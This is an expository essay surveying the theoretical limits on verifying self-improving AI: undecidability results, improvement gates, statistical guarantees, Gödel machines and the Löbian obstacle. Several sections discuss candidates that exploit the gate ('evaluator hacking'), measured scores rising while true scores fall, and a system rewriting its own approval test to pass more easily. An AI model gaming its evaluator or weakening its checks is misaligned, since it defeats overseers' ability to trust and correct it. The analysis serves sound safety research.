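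If the network's input is always L bits long, the judge could in principle check the network's output for all 2^L inputs. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that means 2^784 inputs, or about 10^236. Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge during use instead, and substituting an approved dummy output whenever it rejects the network's own. This is a general version of the line that replaces 0 with 1, and it works even if nobody can interpret the network's internals. The guarantee depends on how well the judge is defined, which they acknowledge is the main practical difficulty.

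Loops can remove the guarantee that a system halts. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that keeps calling the model adds another loop. Melo and colleagues propose a global counter that forces the whole system into a final state. They also suggest a penalty that rises with running time until it outweighs any possible reward. The counter guarantees halting, but the penalty does so only if the system acts to maximise reward minus penalty, and someone would have to prove that it behaves this way.

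In a self-improving system, the time limit would also have to cover successors. Otherwise, a program could write and start a new program just before its own time runs out. Each program would halt, but the chain could continue forever.

Some programming languages can guarantee that programs halt without using a counter. Coq and Idris are two examples from the LessWrong discussion, though Idris guarantees this only for code that passes its totality checker. Roughly speaking, Coq lets a function call itself only on a smaller piece of the data it received, and the data cannot keep shrinking forever.

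Such a language must leave out some functions that halt on every input. Suppose someone lists all its programs that turn one number into another, and defines a function that takes a number n, runs the nth program on n and adds 1. This function always halts, but its answer on input n differs from the nth program's, so no program in the language computes it. The language therefore cannot contain an interpreter that runs all its own programs to completion. A self-improving system written entirely in the language could still run each candidate successor for a limited number of steps.

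Ensuring that a system halts does not, in general, make its other properties decidable. Melo and colleagues write that it does, but their argument works only for inputs of fixed size. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs a program M on an input w for n steps, and outputs 0 if M has halted by then and 1 if it hasn't. This program always halts, and it outputs 0 for some n if and only if M halts on w. A checker that could decide whether any given always-halting program ever outputs 0 would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice pointed out in 1953 that restricting programs to those that always halt doesn't help. He added that even a restriction to primitive recursive functions doesn't help, although their programs fix the number of repetitions of each loop before entering it.

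### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and growing machines

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting attention to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as the computers in a network and the links between them. A sentence of first-order logic can state, for example, that every computer has a link to some other computer. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

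The proof again depends on the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M as a grid, with time steps along one side and memory cells along the other. The sentence specifies how the run begins, how each step follows from the one before, and that M eventually halts. Some finite structure satisfies the sentence if and only if M halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever, so an algorithm that could decide whether a sentence is true in all finite structures would solve the halting problem.

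Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether safety properties hold across all possible finite hardware configurations. He accepts that an exhaustive search can decide this for any one fixed configuration, so his result doesn't rule out analysing one known machine in principle. He argues, however, that a self-modifying system may move to any configuration next. But if there is a known limit on the machine's size, only finitely many configurations are possible, and the result doesn't apply. If there is no limit, the system is in effect a machine with unlimited memory, which Rice's theorem already covered.

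Trakhtenbrot's theorem can be misread in the same way as Rice's. It rules out an algorithm that works for every sentence, but a designer may care about a single safety condition that is easy to prove for structures of every size. Searching all configurations up to a realistic size limit is possible in principle, but would take far too much computation.

In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether safety can survive self-modification. The analysis covers a total procedure for rewriting programs, where what the new program computes depends only on what the old one computed. A program keeps its status if it is safe both before and after the rewrite, or unsafe both times. Whether it does so is a semantic property of the original program. If some programs keep their status and others don't, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide which programs do.

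He then claims that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the rewrite. His own example contradicts this. It counts a program as safe if it halts on every input, and the rewrite keeps the program's behaviour on input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. No rewritten program is safe, so the answer for a known safe program is always no. The original question is undecidable here only because answering it requires deciding whether the old program was safe.

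The stronger claim is true of some other rewrites. Let "safe" mean never outputting 0, and let the rewrite subtract 1 from every positive output. A safe program becomes unsafe if it ever outputs 1, and no algorithm can decide for every safe program whether it will. Changing the last line of the two-line template to "output 1" proves this. But a rewrite that adds 1 to every output keeps every safe program safe however many times the system applies it, even though the outputs keep changing.

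Gumbau Mezquita's broader conclusion is therefore too strong. He claims that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. Elsewhere in the preprint, he allows that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a small, fixed set of rewrites, although this restriction would somewhat limit its self-improvement.

He also argues that any checker that finishes can examine only finitely many of a program's outputs, so the program could misbehave just outside the range checked. This is a fair objection to testing, but a checker can also read the code or a proof about it, and a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

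### Programs designed for proof

The seL4 microkernel is an example of such proofs applied to software that people use. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and which programs may communicate. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The group proved that 7,500 lines of the C code behave as the specification requires. Its members wrote the 200,000 lines of proof by hand, about 27 for each verified line of code, and checked them with the proof assistant Isabelle. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, new research and new tools.

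The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, as well as proofs about access control. They also explain that they designed the kernel to make verification tractable. We can therefore infer little from the proof's success about how hard it would be to verify a program that wasn't designed for verification.

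seL4's *Fact Sheet* gives the current size of the proofs as 1.3 million lines and reports no violations of the verified properties since 2009. The project allows no change to the code without validating the proof, so it has kept these guarantees through a long series of successors. People choose the changes and maintain the proofs, but nothing in Rice's theorem prevents a program from doing the same work.

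CompCert, a C compiler, goes further by covering an open-ended family of programs with one proof. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes the proof that a compiled program keeps the behaviour of its source code. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, but CompCert avoids this problem by constructing each new program through steps that Leroy proved correct for every source program the compiler successfully translates. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) puts the effort at 4 person-years and 50,000 lines of Coq, for a compiler of roughly 10,000 lines. According to the CompCert documentation (2025), the developers wrote most of the compiler in Coq's own language, so a large and useful program can be written almost entirely in a language that guarantees halting.

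Outside testing supports CompCert's correctness proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, as quoted by the seL4 project, describes spending about six CPU-years looking for cases in which CompCert produced wrong code. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study in which testers had found no such cases. In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced that it had qualified for use with critical flight software on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

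CompCert guarantees that the new program does what the old one did, so its optimisations can make a program faster or smaller but cannot give it new abilities. A rewrite that makes a system better at chess or at designing software has to change what the system computes, so a proof that its behaviour has stayed the same cannot show that such a rewrite is an improvement.

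## Whether a program can recognise an improvement to itself

To recognise an improvement, a self-improving system has to compare two programs. A chess program that wins half its games is an improvement on one that wins a third, but not on one that wins most. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues give every program p a score J(p), and define a candidate q as an improvement on p if J(q) is greater than J(p). The score stands for what the designers really want, so there may be no algorithm that computes it.

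A gate must accept or reject every candidate it receives. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Moser and colleagues use a very simple score to prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Suppose the present program p outputs 0 and so scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a candidate q can obtain its own text, run the gate on p and q, and then make the gate's answer wrong. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected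 an improvement.

This is the same construction as the contrary program, with a gate in place of the predictor. It works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem once p is fixed. Their proof adds an explicit candidate, q, which they describe as the formal counterpart of "evaluator hacking", where a system exploits the test instead of doing the task. The comparison is loose, because a system that games its tests produces bad changes that pass, whereas q may equally well be a good change that fails.

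### Searching for one improvement

A self-improving system doesn't need to judge every candidate if it can find one improvement. Suppose a searcher receives the current program and the code of a generator that produces an endless list of candidates. The searcher must always finish, returning an improvement from the list if there is one and nothing otherwise. This looks easier than judging every candidate, because the searcher can skip the hard ones and study how the generator works.

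Moser and colleagues show that no searcher can, for every generator, return an improvement on a program p if one is proposed and nothing otherwise. They construct a generator that proposes a program q first and p every time after that. The program q runs the searcher on p and this same generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, it is wrong because q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it returns p, it is wrong because p is no better than itself. If it returns nothing, it has missed q, which then scores 1.

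The proof works only if the searcher must succeed with every generator. A searcher that sometimes gives up can still be sound, and its value depends on how often it can confirm the improvements that come up in practice.

### Coin flips, secrecy and human reviewers

No gate that always finishes can judge every pair of programs correctly at least two-thirds of the time, even if it uses coin flips that the candidate can't predict. Suppose one could. Because it finishes however the coins fall, it can use only a limited number of flips on a given pair. An ordinary program could then try every possible sequence of flips (1,024 of them for ten flips), calculate the exact chance that the gate accepts, and accept if the chance is at least one half. That program would be right about every pair, which is impossible.

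Keeping the gate's code secret stops a proposer from deliberately constructing q, but the gate would still be wrong about q if q ever came up. For this reason, Moser and colleagues treat secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. It still helps, because a gate in use only has to be right about the candidates it receives, and secrecy makes the bad ones harder to construct.

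The theorems cover only fully automatic gates, not gates that consult a person. They leave open whether human review helps and whether people can judge the difficult candidates correctly.

### Limits on time and proposals

Both guarantees become possible when the system limits every part of the evaluation. Under the limited score, a program gets 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The searcher checks the first B proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, runs each for at most T steps, and returns the first that scores higher than p. This search always finishes, and any program it returns is an improvement on the limited score. It also finds an improvement if there is one among the B proposals and the generator produces them all in time.

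The contrary candidate no longer works, because it has to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The searcher can calculate new limits for each program and generator, provided that it fixes them before it starts the evaluation.

### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

A guarantee about the measured score does not cover successes that come after the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how a chain of updates can go wrong, and four tasks are enough to illustrate this. The true score counts the tasks that a program eventually gets right, while the measured score counts only those it gets right before the time limit.

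| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | fast | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

"Slow" means that the program gives the right answer after the time limit. Each update brings one slow answer within the limit and makes another wrong. The first change raises the measured score, but the second doesn't lower it, because the slow answer already counted as a failure. A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score therefore accepts both updates. With 2k tasks, k updates can raise the measured score from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

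This happens even though none of the programs refers to the gate and nothing is trying to deceive it. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the scores of 4, 3 and 2. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of checks. The example assumes that late answers are worth as much as prompt ones. If users need an answer before the deadline, the measured score is the true one and both updates are real improvements.

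Moser and colleagues use classical proof methods, and their theorems are worst-case results about gates and searchers that must work for all programs. They say explicitly that the theorems do not rule out self-improvement or a useful gate for a restricted setting. The drift example proves that a chain of accepted updates can do harm, but it does not show that such chains are common.

### Having the right procedure and knowing it

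A system can also reach a correct procedure without being able to tell that it is correct. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, illustrates this with a learner that questions a teacher who has a secret rule. The rule answers yes or no for every whole number. The learner knows only that the rule looks at some subset of the number's last three binary digits and answers yes if an odd number of them are 1, which leaves eight possible rules.

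Suppose the secret rule looks at the last two binary digits of a number. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers no, yes and yes. A rule that looks only at the third digit from the right would give the same three answers, so a learner that tested it on these questions would find no mistake. But that rule gives no for the number 1 (001), and the secret rule gives yes.

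The answers for 3 and 5 leave two possible rules of this kind, and both give yes for 6, so asking about 6 taught the learner nothing. If the learner asks about 1 instead, only the secret rule remains, and the learner can then answer for every whole number without the teacher.

A learner that stopped after two questions and happened to guess the secret rule would never make a mistake afterwards, but it would have no proof that its procedure was correct. Having the correct procedure may be enough for self-improvement. The system needs the proof when it has to decide whether it can safely stop checking.

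The proof also relies on the learner knowing in advance that only the last three digits matter. Lu shows that no algorithm can extract this sort of knowledge from arbitrary programs, again because of the halting problem. Suppose one program always answers no, and another answers yes to a number t if some program M halts within t steps, and no otherwise. The two differ only if M halts. If we had a finite list of inputs that was certain to expose any difference, we could find out whether M halts by running both programs on it, so no algorithm can always supply such a list. If somebody already knows that the two programs differ, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually expose the difference.

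Lu's experiments compare learners that seek certainty with learners that accept a small risk. In one setting, 99% of the questions came from a restricted set of common cases. Learners using a statistical rule to keep the error rate at or below 2% dismissed the teacher in about 91% of 600 trials. Their error rate then averaged about 0.3% and never exceeded 2%. Learners that waited for the incoming questions to settle every answer dismissed the teacher in fewer than 5% of trials. But relying on weak evidence can also lead to errors. In a setting with more rare cases, learners that stopped once their predictions looked stable exceeded the 2% error rate in 193 of 600 trials.

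### Changes that outgrow the data

Self-modification can make evidence less reliable by widening the range of rules a learner can choose from. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) measure the capacity of this range by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can fit under every possible labelling.

One of their examples is a learner that labels each point on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can fit any labels on two points, but not three points labelled yes, no, yes. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten points, even if they came from coin flips. A perfect score on ten examples is therefore no evidence that a learner using degree 9 has learned anything. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves the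 fit can keep improving its score without getting any better at predicting new cases.

Under a standard guarantee of learnability, a learner given enough examples will probably come close to the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the examples. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the combined capacity of all the rules the learner could reach is limited. Limiting the capacity of each version of the learner separately is not enough. For example, a version with only one rule has zero capacity, but a learner that can switch to any such version can reach every possible rule.

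The remedy sets two conditions for accepting a change. The candidate must beat the present version on separate validation examples by enough to cover sampling error plus a fixed margin, and its rules must belong to a set of limited capacity that the designers chose before looking at those examples. The capacity limit can be higher when there are more training data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least the margin, which also limits the number of accepted changes. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best rule in the set has an error rate of 10%, and the margin is 2 percentage points, there can be at most ten.

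A program can still learn after it loses the guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do far better on new cases than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that a learner will keep expanding until the guarantee fails also assumes that the learner's own measure of success directly rewards extra capacity. The theory requires all the examples to come independently from one unchanging source, which is unrealistic for a system that chooses its own data or works in a changing environment.

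### Trade-offs between skills

Yampolskiy writes that "No change is strictly an improvement", because a gain in one area always comes with a loss in another. He asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. This difficulty would remain even if every score were easy to compute.

The general claim is too strong. Stopping each pass of the sorting program one place earlier saves comparisons on some lists and adds none on any list, though the program must keep one extra count. A system can also keep both the chess version and the poker version and use whichever suits the game.

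When a real trade-off remains, whether a change is an improvement depends on how much each skill matters. Suppose a candidate wins 10 more games in every hundred at chess and 6 fewer at poker. It will win more games overall if more than three-eighths of them are chess. If the gate correctly accepts the candidate and the share of chess later falls below three-eighths, the change will have made the system worse.

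Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues on similar grounds that claims of general ability mean nothing without a stated distribution of tasks, and that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can make such a claim false. But if scores run from 0 to 1, replacing one task in a thousand changes the average by at most 0.001, so it can only change the result for a system that was already close to the pass mark. Majumdar also concludes that no computable procedure, including the system's own, can soundly and completely certify general ability. A system can still improve without such a certificate, as long as it can compare two versions of itself on the tasks it is meant to do.

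### Testing for greater ability

Yampolskiy argues that to make that comparison, a self-improving system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he calls an unsolved problem. A weaker system can do this easily for some tasks. A chess program can play a thousand games against its successor and count the wins, even if it doesn't understand why the successor's moves are good. Similarly, anyone can check that a list is in order without knowing how to sort it quickly.

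The problem is harder when only an expert can tell which of two results is better, as when choosing a research direction. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that AI systems reliably improve their outputs when they can check those outputs against external signals. They conclude that self-improvement "is only as real as its verification", and that people remain the final check until AI systems can reliably evaluate open-ended research.

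### Errors that build up over generations

Yampolskiy also worries about bugs that don't affect performance at first. These are hard to detect, so they may accumulate from one generation to the next until the system breaks down or starts misjudging its successors. Even if each accepted change has only an independent 1% chance of containing a hidden fault, the chance of at least one fault after 100 changes is about 63%.

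The effect of wrongly accepting a change depends on how harmful the change is and whether later changes repair it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports a 30-round test of AI agents that revised their own prompts, memory and working methods while the underlying language model stayed the same. A "greedy" gate accepted any update that scored higher on the validation examples. On average, about 46% of the updates it accepted were not improvements on a separate set of test questions. A statistical gate reduced this to about 3%.

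Yet the agents with the greedy gate still had a final gain of about 23.6 percentage points, averaged across the reported results for three benchmarks and two models, compared with 24.8 for the statistical gate. A gate can therefore be far from sound and still allow substantial improvement, at least over 30 rounds. Two stricter gates, which limited the chance of making even one mistake in the whole run, did much worse. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all the runs.

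The strict gates used a method from *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) that replaces proof of improvement with statistical evidence. The system divides a total allowance for error, such as 5%, among its tests. It can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first test, about 0.8% on the second and 0.4% on the third, and keep reducing the allowance so that the total never exceeds 5%. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, however long the process runs.

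Later tests therefore require stronger evidence, and small gains take many comparisons to confirm. Under a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple test, about 2,100 paired comparisons give a 90% chance of accepting a gain of ten percentage points, with a 5% chance of error. For a gain of one point, the figure is about 211,000. If improvements get smaller as a system gets better, the number of comparisons needed to recognise them will rise steeply.

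Limiting the risk of accepting harmful changes may also bring progress to an end. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a safety gate to work indefinitely. The risks of all its decisions must add up to a finite total, while the expected number of useful changes it accepts must grow without limit. Wu and colleagues prove that a gate with a lifetime allowance for error cannot keep accepting changes forever if the strength of the fresh evidence from each test has a fixed limit. A system can avoid this outcome by collecting more evidence as it goes on.

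Gao and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee that limits the expected share of harmful updates among those accepted. In their main experiments, the formal limit was 30%, and a loss counted as harmful only if it was at least ten percentage points. Five accepted updates could therefore each cause a nine-point loss without breaking the guarantee. Earlier researchers on medical software, cited by Wu and colleagues, call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It did not happen in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the largest average fall from an earlier peak with their gate was 0.27 points.

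### What statistical evidence leaves unprotected

Statistical evidence answers many of Yampolskiy's objections, because a gate can be useful without certainty. But it guards only against drops in the score that the gate measures. In the four-task example, more data would strengthen the evidence for accepting both updates, since the measured score does rise.

A higher average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose a candidate performs better on ordinary requests but deletes the user's files once in 10,000 uses. A test of 2,000 uses has about an 82% chance of containing no deletions. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit such catastrophic losses and cannot correct a badly chosen objective or contaminated test data.

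The guarantee also assumes that the test resembles the conditions in which the system will work, but a successful change can alter those conditions. For example, if a programming assistant gets better, people may start giving it harder problems. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) estimates how far an accepted change shifts the tasks and requires stronger evidence to allow for that shift. According to Wu and colleagues, Sengupta does not prove that the complete method is safe.

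The gate also needs protection, because a system that can rewrite it could make it easier to pass, and every later candidate would then face the weaker test. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of the error allowance out of the system's reach. Wang and colleagues require the gate either to stay fixed or to change only in ways that preserve the limit on capacity. They acknowledge that this leads to a regress, since the rule for changing the gate then needs protection as well. Neither scheme lets a system rewrite all of itself freely, because the part that decides what counts as an improvement needs some justification other than its own approval.

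## Proving that a rewrite is safe to make

Keeping the test that approves rewrites out of a system's reach protects the test, but also means that it never improves. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a design without a protected part. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the part that approves rewrites, as long as it first proves that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it and whose theorems are also the source of its main difficulty.

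### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a program in two parts. A problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for useful changes to the program. The program also contains axioms, statements that its proofs may take for granted. They describe the initial program's text, how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the designers know about the environment, and how to calculate utility, typically the total reward expected over the machine's remaining life. The program can produce the description of its own text as a quine does.

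The axioms are very detailed. One of Schmidhuber's examples specifies that the number pointing to the current instruction rises by one at each step unless a particular bit signals a jump. With enough axioms like this, the machine can reason about what a piece of code would do on its own hardware.

The searcher tests small programs called proof techniques, which write proofs. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what it has just read in memory, so it cannot insert a line that doesn't follow. Longer techniques get a smaller share of the searcher's time. With ten possible instructions, a technique of three instructions gets a thousandth of the time, and one of 20 instructions gets one part in 10^20. Schmidhuber shows that dividing time this way slows the search by a factor that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem,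 but the factor can be enormous. If the 20-instruction technique needs 1,000 steps, the searcher may take about 10^23 steps to finish it. The machine could rewrite the searcher to shorten the delay, but the original searcher would still have to find the first proof.

The search succeeds when a technique proves a target theorem about some new program:

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Here u is the expected utility, which accounts for the time spent on computation. The machine then switches to the new program, which may replace everything in the old one, including the proof searcher.

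### In what sense the switch is optimal

The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the unchanged machine might do later. Suppose one rewrite would earn 2 extra units of reward, but waiting would let the searcher find another that earns 10, and the machine can make only one of them. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber calls each switch "globally optimal" in the sense that switching has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

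The guarantee is only relative to what this searcher could find, and a machine that never proves a target theorem satisfies it by never changing. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, but the guarantee also needs them to be true, since consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly.

Schmidhuber states several limits. A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that its axioms cannot prove useful, and in some artificial environments it can never prove any target theorem. A realistic machine also misses improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. He replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This reply is weak, because people often adopt improvements on the evidence of tests. A Gödel machine can use such evidence only if its axioms about probability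 let it prove that the evidence is good enough.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. T ⊢ A means that the theory T proves the statement A. Proofs are strings of symbols, so a theory that includes basic arithmetic can also express the claim that it proves A. This claim is written □A.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. In symbols, T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1).

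The logician Martin Löb published a stronger result in 1955. For the same kind of theory and any statement A:

if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if A is provable in this theory, then A is true" only when it already proves A. For example, a theory that could prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in this theory, then it is true" would already prove the conjecture, even though that statement seems harmless.

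The proof uses a sentence L that states "if T proves L, then A". Logicians construct L in much the same way as a quine. Suppose T proves □A → A. If T proves L, it also proves □L, and from these two facts it proves A. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves □L → □A and therefore □L → A. L states □L → A, so T proves L. T then also proves □L, and from □L and □L → A it proves A.

Gödel's theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is "0 = 1". The statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent, so T can prove it only if T also proves 0 = 1.

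### Why the agent cannot approve a copy of itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives it for a simple agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests other actions, each with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid.

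Anyone who believes what T proves can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback. The difficulty comes when the suggested action is to install a successor of the same design, with an equally good fallback. The agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will either use its fallback or take an action that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, the agent needs to know that what T proves is true, which is the step from □A to A.

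By Löb's theorem, T can prove that step only if it already proves A. Here, T would have to prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible choice. An agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. If the designers add the missing step as a general axiom, T becomes inconsistent and can "prove" that any action is good.

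*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds that the paradoxes remain even if a machine is allowed to act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A. This is because the machine may still prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to infer A.

An agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own. Let T₀ be standard set theory, let T₁ add the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot repeat the argument. Starting with a higher theory in the sequence allows more rewrites, but still a finite number. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, although the rewrites are supposed to make the system more capable.

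Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines too. A machine that decides against a rewrite keeps the same axioms, and it cannot prove that they are consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that, if left unchanged, it will derive a contradiction and use it to justify any program, which might happen to be the best one. They conclude that the machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

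A machine can prove that some rewrites are worth making without a general proof that its later rewrites will be good. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world where the most rewarding behaviour is to press a lever forever, while the initial program is busy with a long set-up phase. The machine can prove that switching now is better, because even if it stayed unchanged and found the ideal policy a moment later, it would have missed some presses. Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher finds later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are good, and the machine has no general proof that they will be. The lack of such a proof matters most for changes whose benefits come through later changes, and recursive self-improvement depends on changes of this kind.

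### The button that nobody presses

Relaxing the restriction on trust creates the opposite problem. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or find an argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that its goal will be met either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button.

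This is the procrastination paradox. Each version relies on the next one's argument, which relies on a still later one, so no version ever has to press the button. The argument is formally valid if the agent assumes that whatever its successor proves is true. An agent limited to standard set theory cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way standard set theory solves the paradox. A deadline would also end the procrastination, because the version facing it couldn't pass the job on.

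### Ways round the obstacle

Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of true theories in which an agent using one theory can trust the next, so it can keep rewriting itself without running out of axioms. The agent can trust the next theory only on claims that, if false, would be refuted at some specific time. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" is such a claim, but "the button will eventually be pressed" isn't, because however long the button goes unpressed, it could still be pressed later. Fallenstein and Nate Soares show that a comparison of total rewards can also take this form if later rewards count for less and less.

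Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. In a note from a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite sequences in which each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true, for claims of every kind. These theories are true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. Such a theory could prove that the agent presses the button at some step even though the only such step is one of the extra numbers, so the agent never presses it.

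Other proposals replace proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It avoids the paradoxes of self-reference by estimating those probabilities inexactly, though the error can be made as small as one likes. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it still procrastinates in almost the same way as the proof-based agents.

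*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with pointing out that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their own design. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, so they drop the requirement that an agent prove its actions will succeed.

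*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the more general goal of "Vingean reflection", named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent should be able to trust that its future self will use its intelligence for the same goals, without predicting exactly what it will do. Recursive self-improvement needs this kind of trust because an agent that could predict every move of a smarter successor would already be as capable. But Vingean reflection describes the problem more than it solves it. The results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for any outcome above a threshold.

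Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, deals with uncertainty about mathematics. The algorithm sets prices for mathematical statements, as if traders were betting on them, and treats the prices as probabilities. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, for example, it should come to give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10%. No trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. As a result, the algorithm eventually learns to trust its own later judgements in a certain sense, without having to prove that they are right. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, so they give little help to an agent that must decide now whether to install a successor.

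Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two replacements. Löb's theorem follows from a few basic assumptions about provability, so any logic that avoids it has to drop or weaken an assumption that usually seems obvious.

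### The improvements that proof misses

Even if an agent could trust its successors completely, it would still miss some improvements if it required a proof for every change. Moser and colleagues observe in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a gate that accepts a change only with a correct proof of improvement is sound but rejects infinitely many real improvements.

The argument compares the changes that the gate would accept with the changes that are real improvements. A computer can list every change the gate would accept by generating all possible proofs and checking them. But no computer can list all the real improvements and nothing else, even for the simple score used in the argument, which is 1 only for programs that output 1 on the input 0. An improvement on this score must start from a program that scores 0, and some programs score 0 only because they run forever, which no general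 procedure can confirm. The two sets of changes must therefore differ. If the gate missed only ten improvements, or any other finite number, someone could add them to its list by hand and obtain a complete list, which is impossible.

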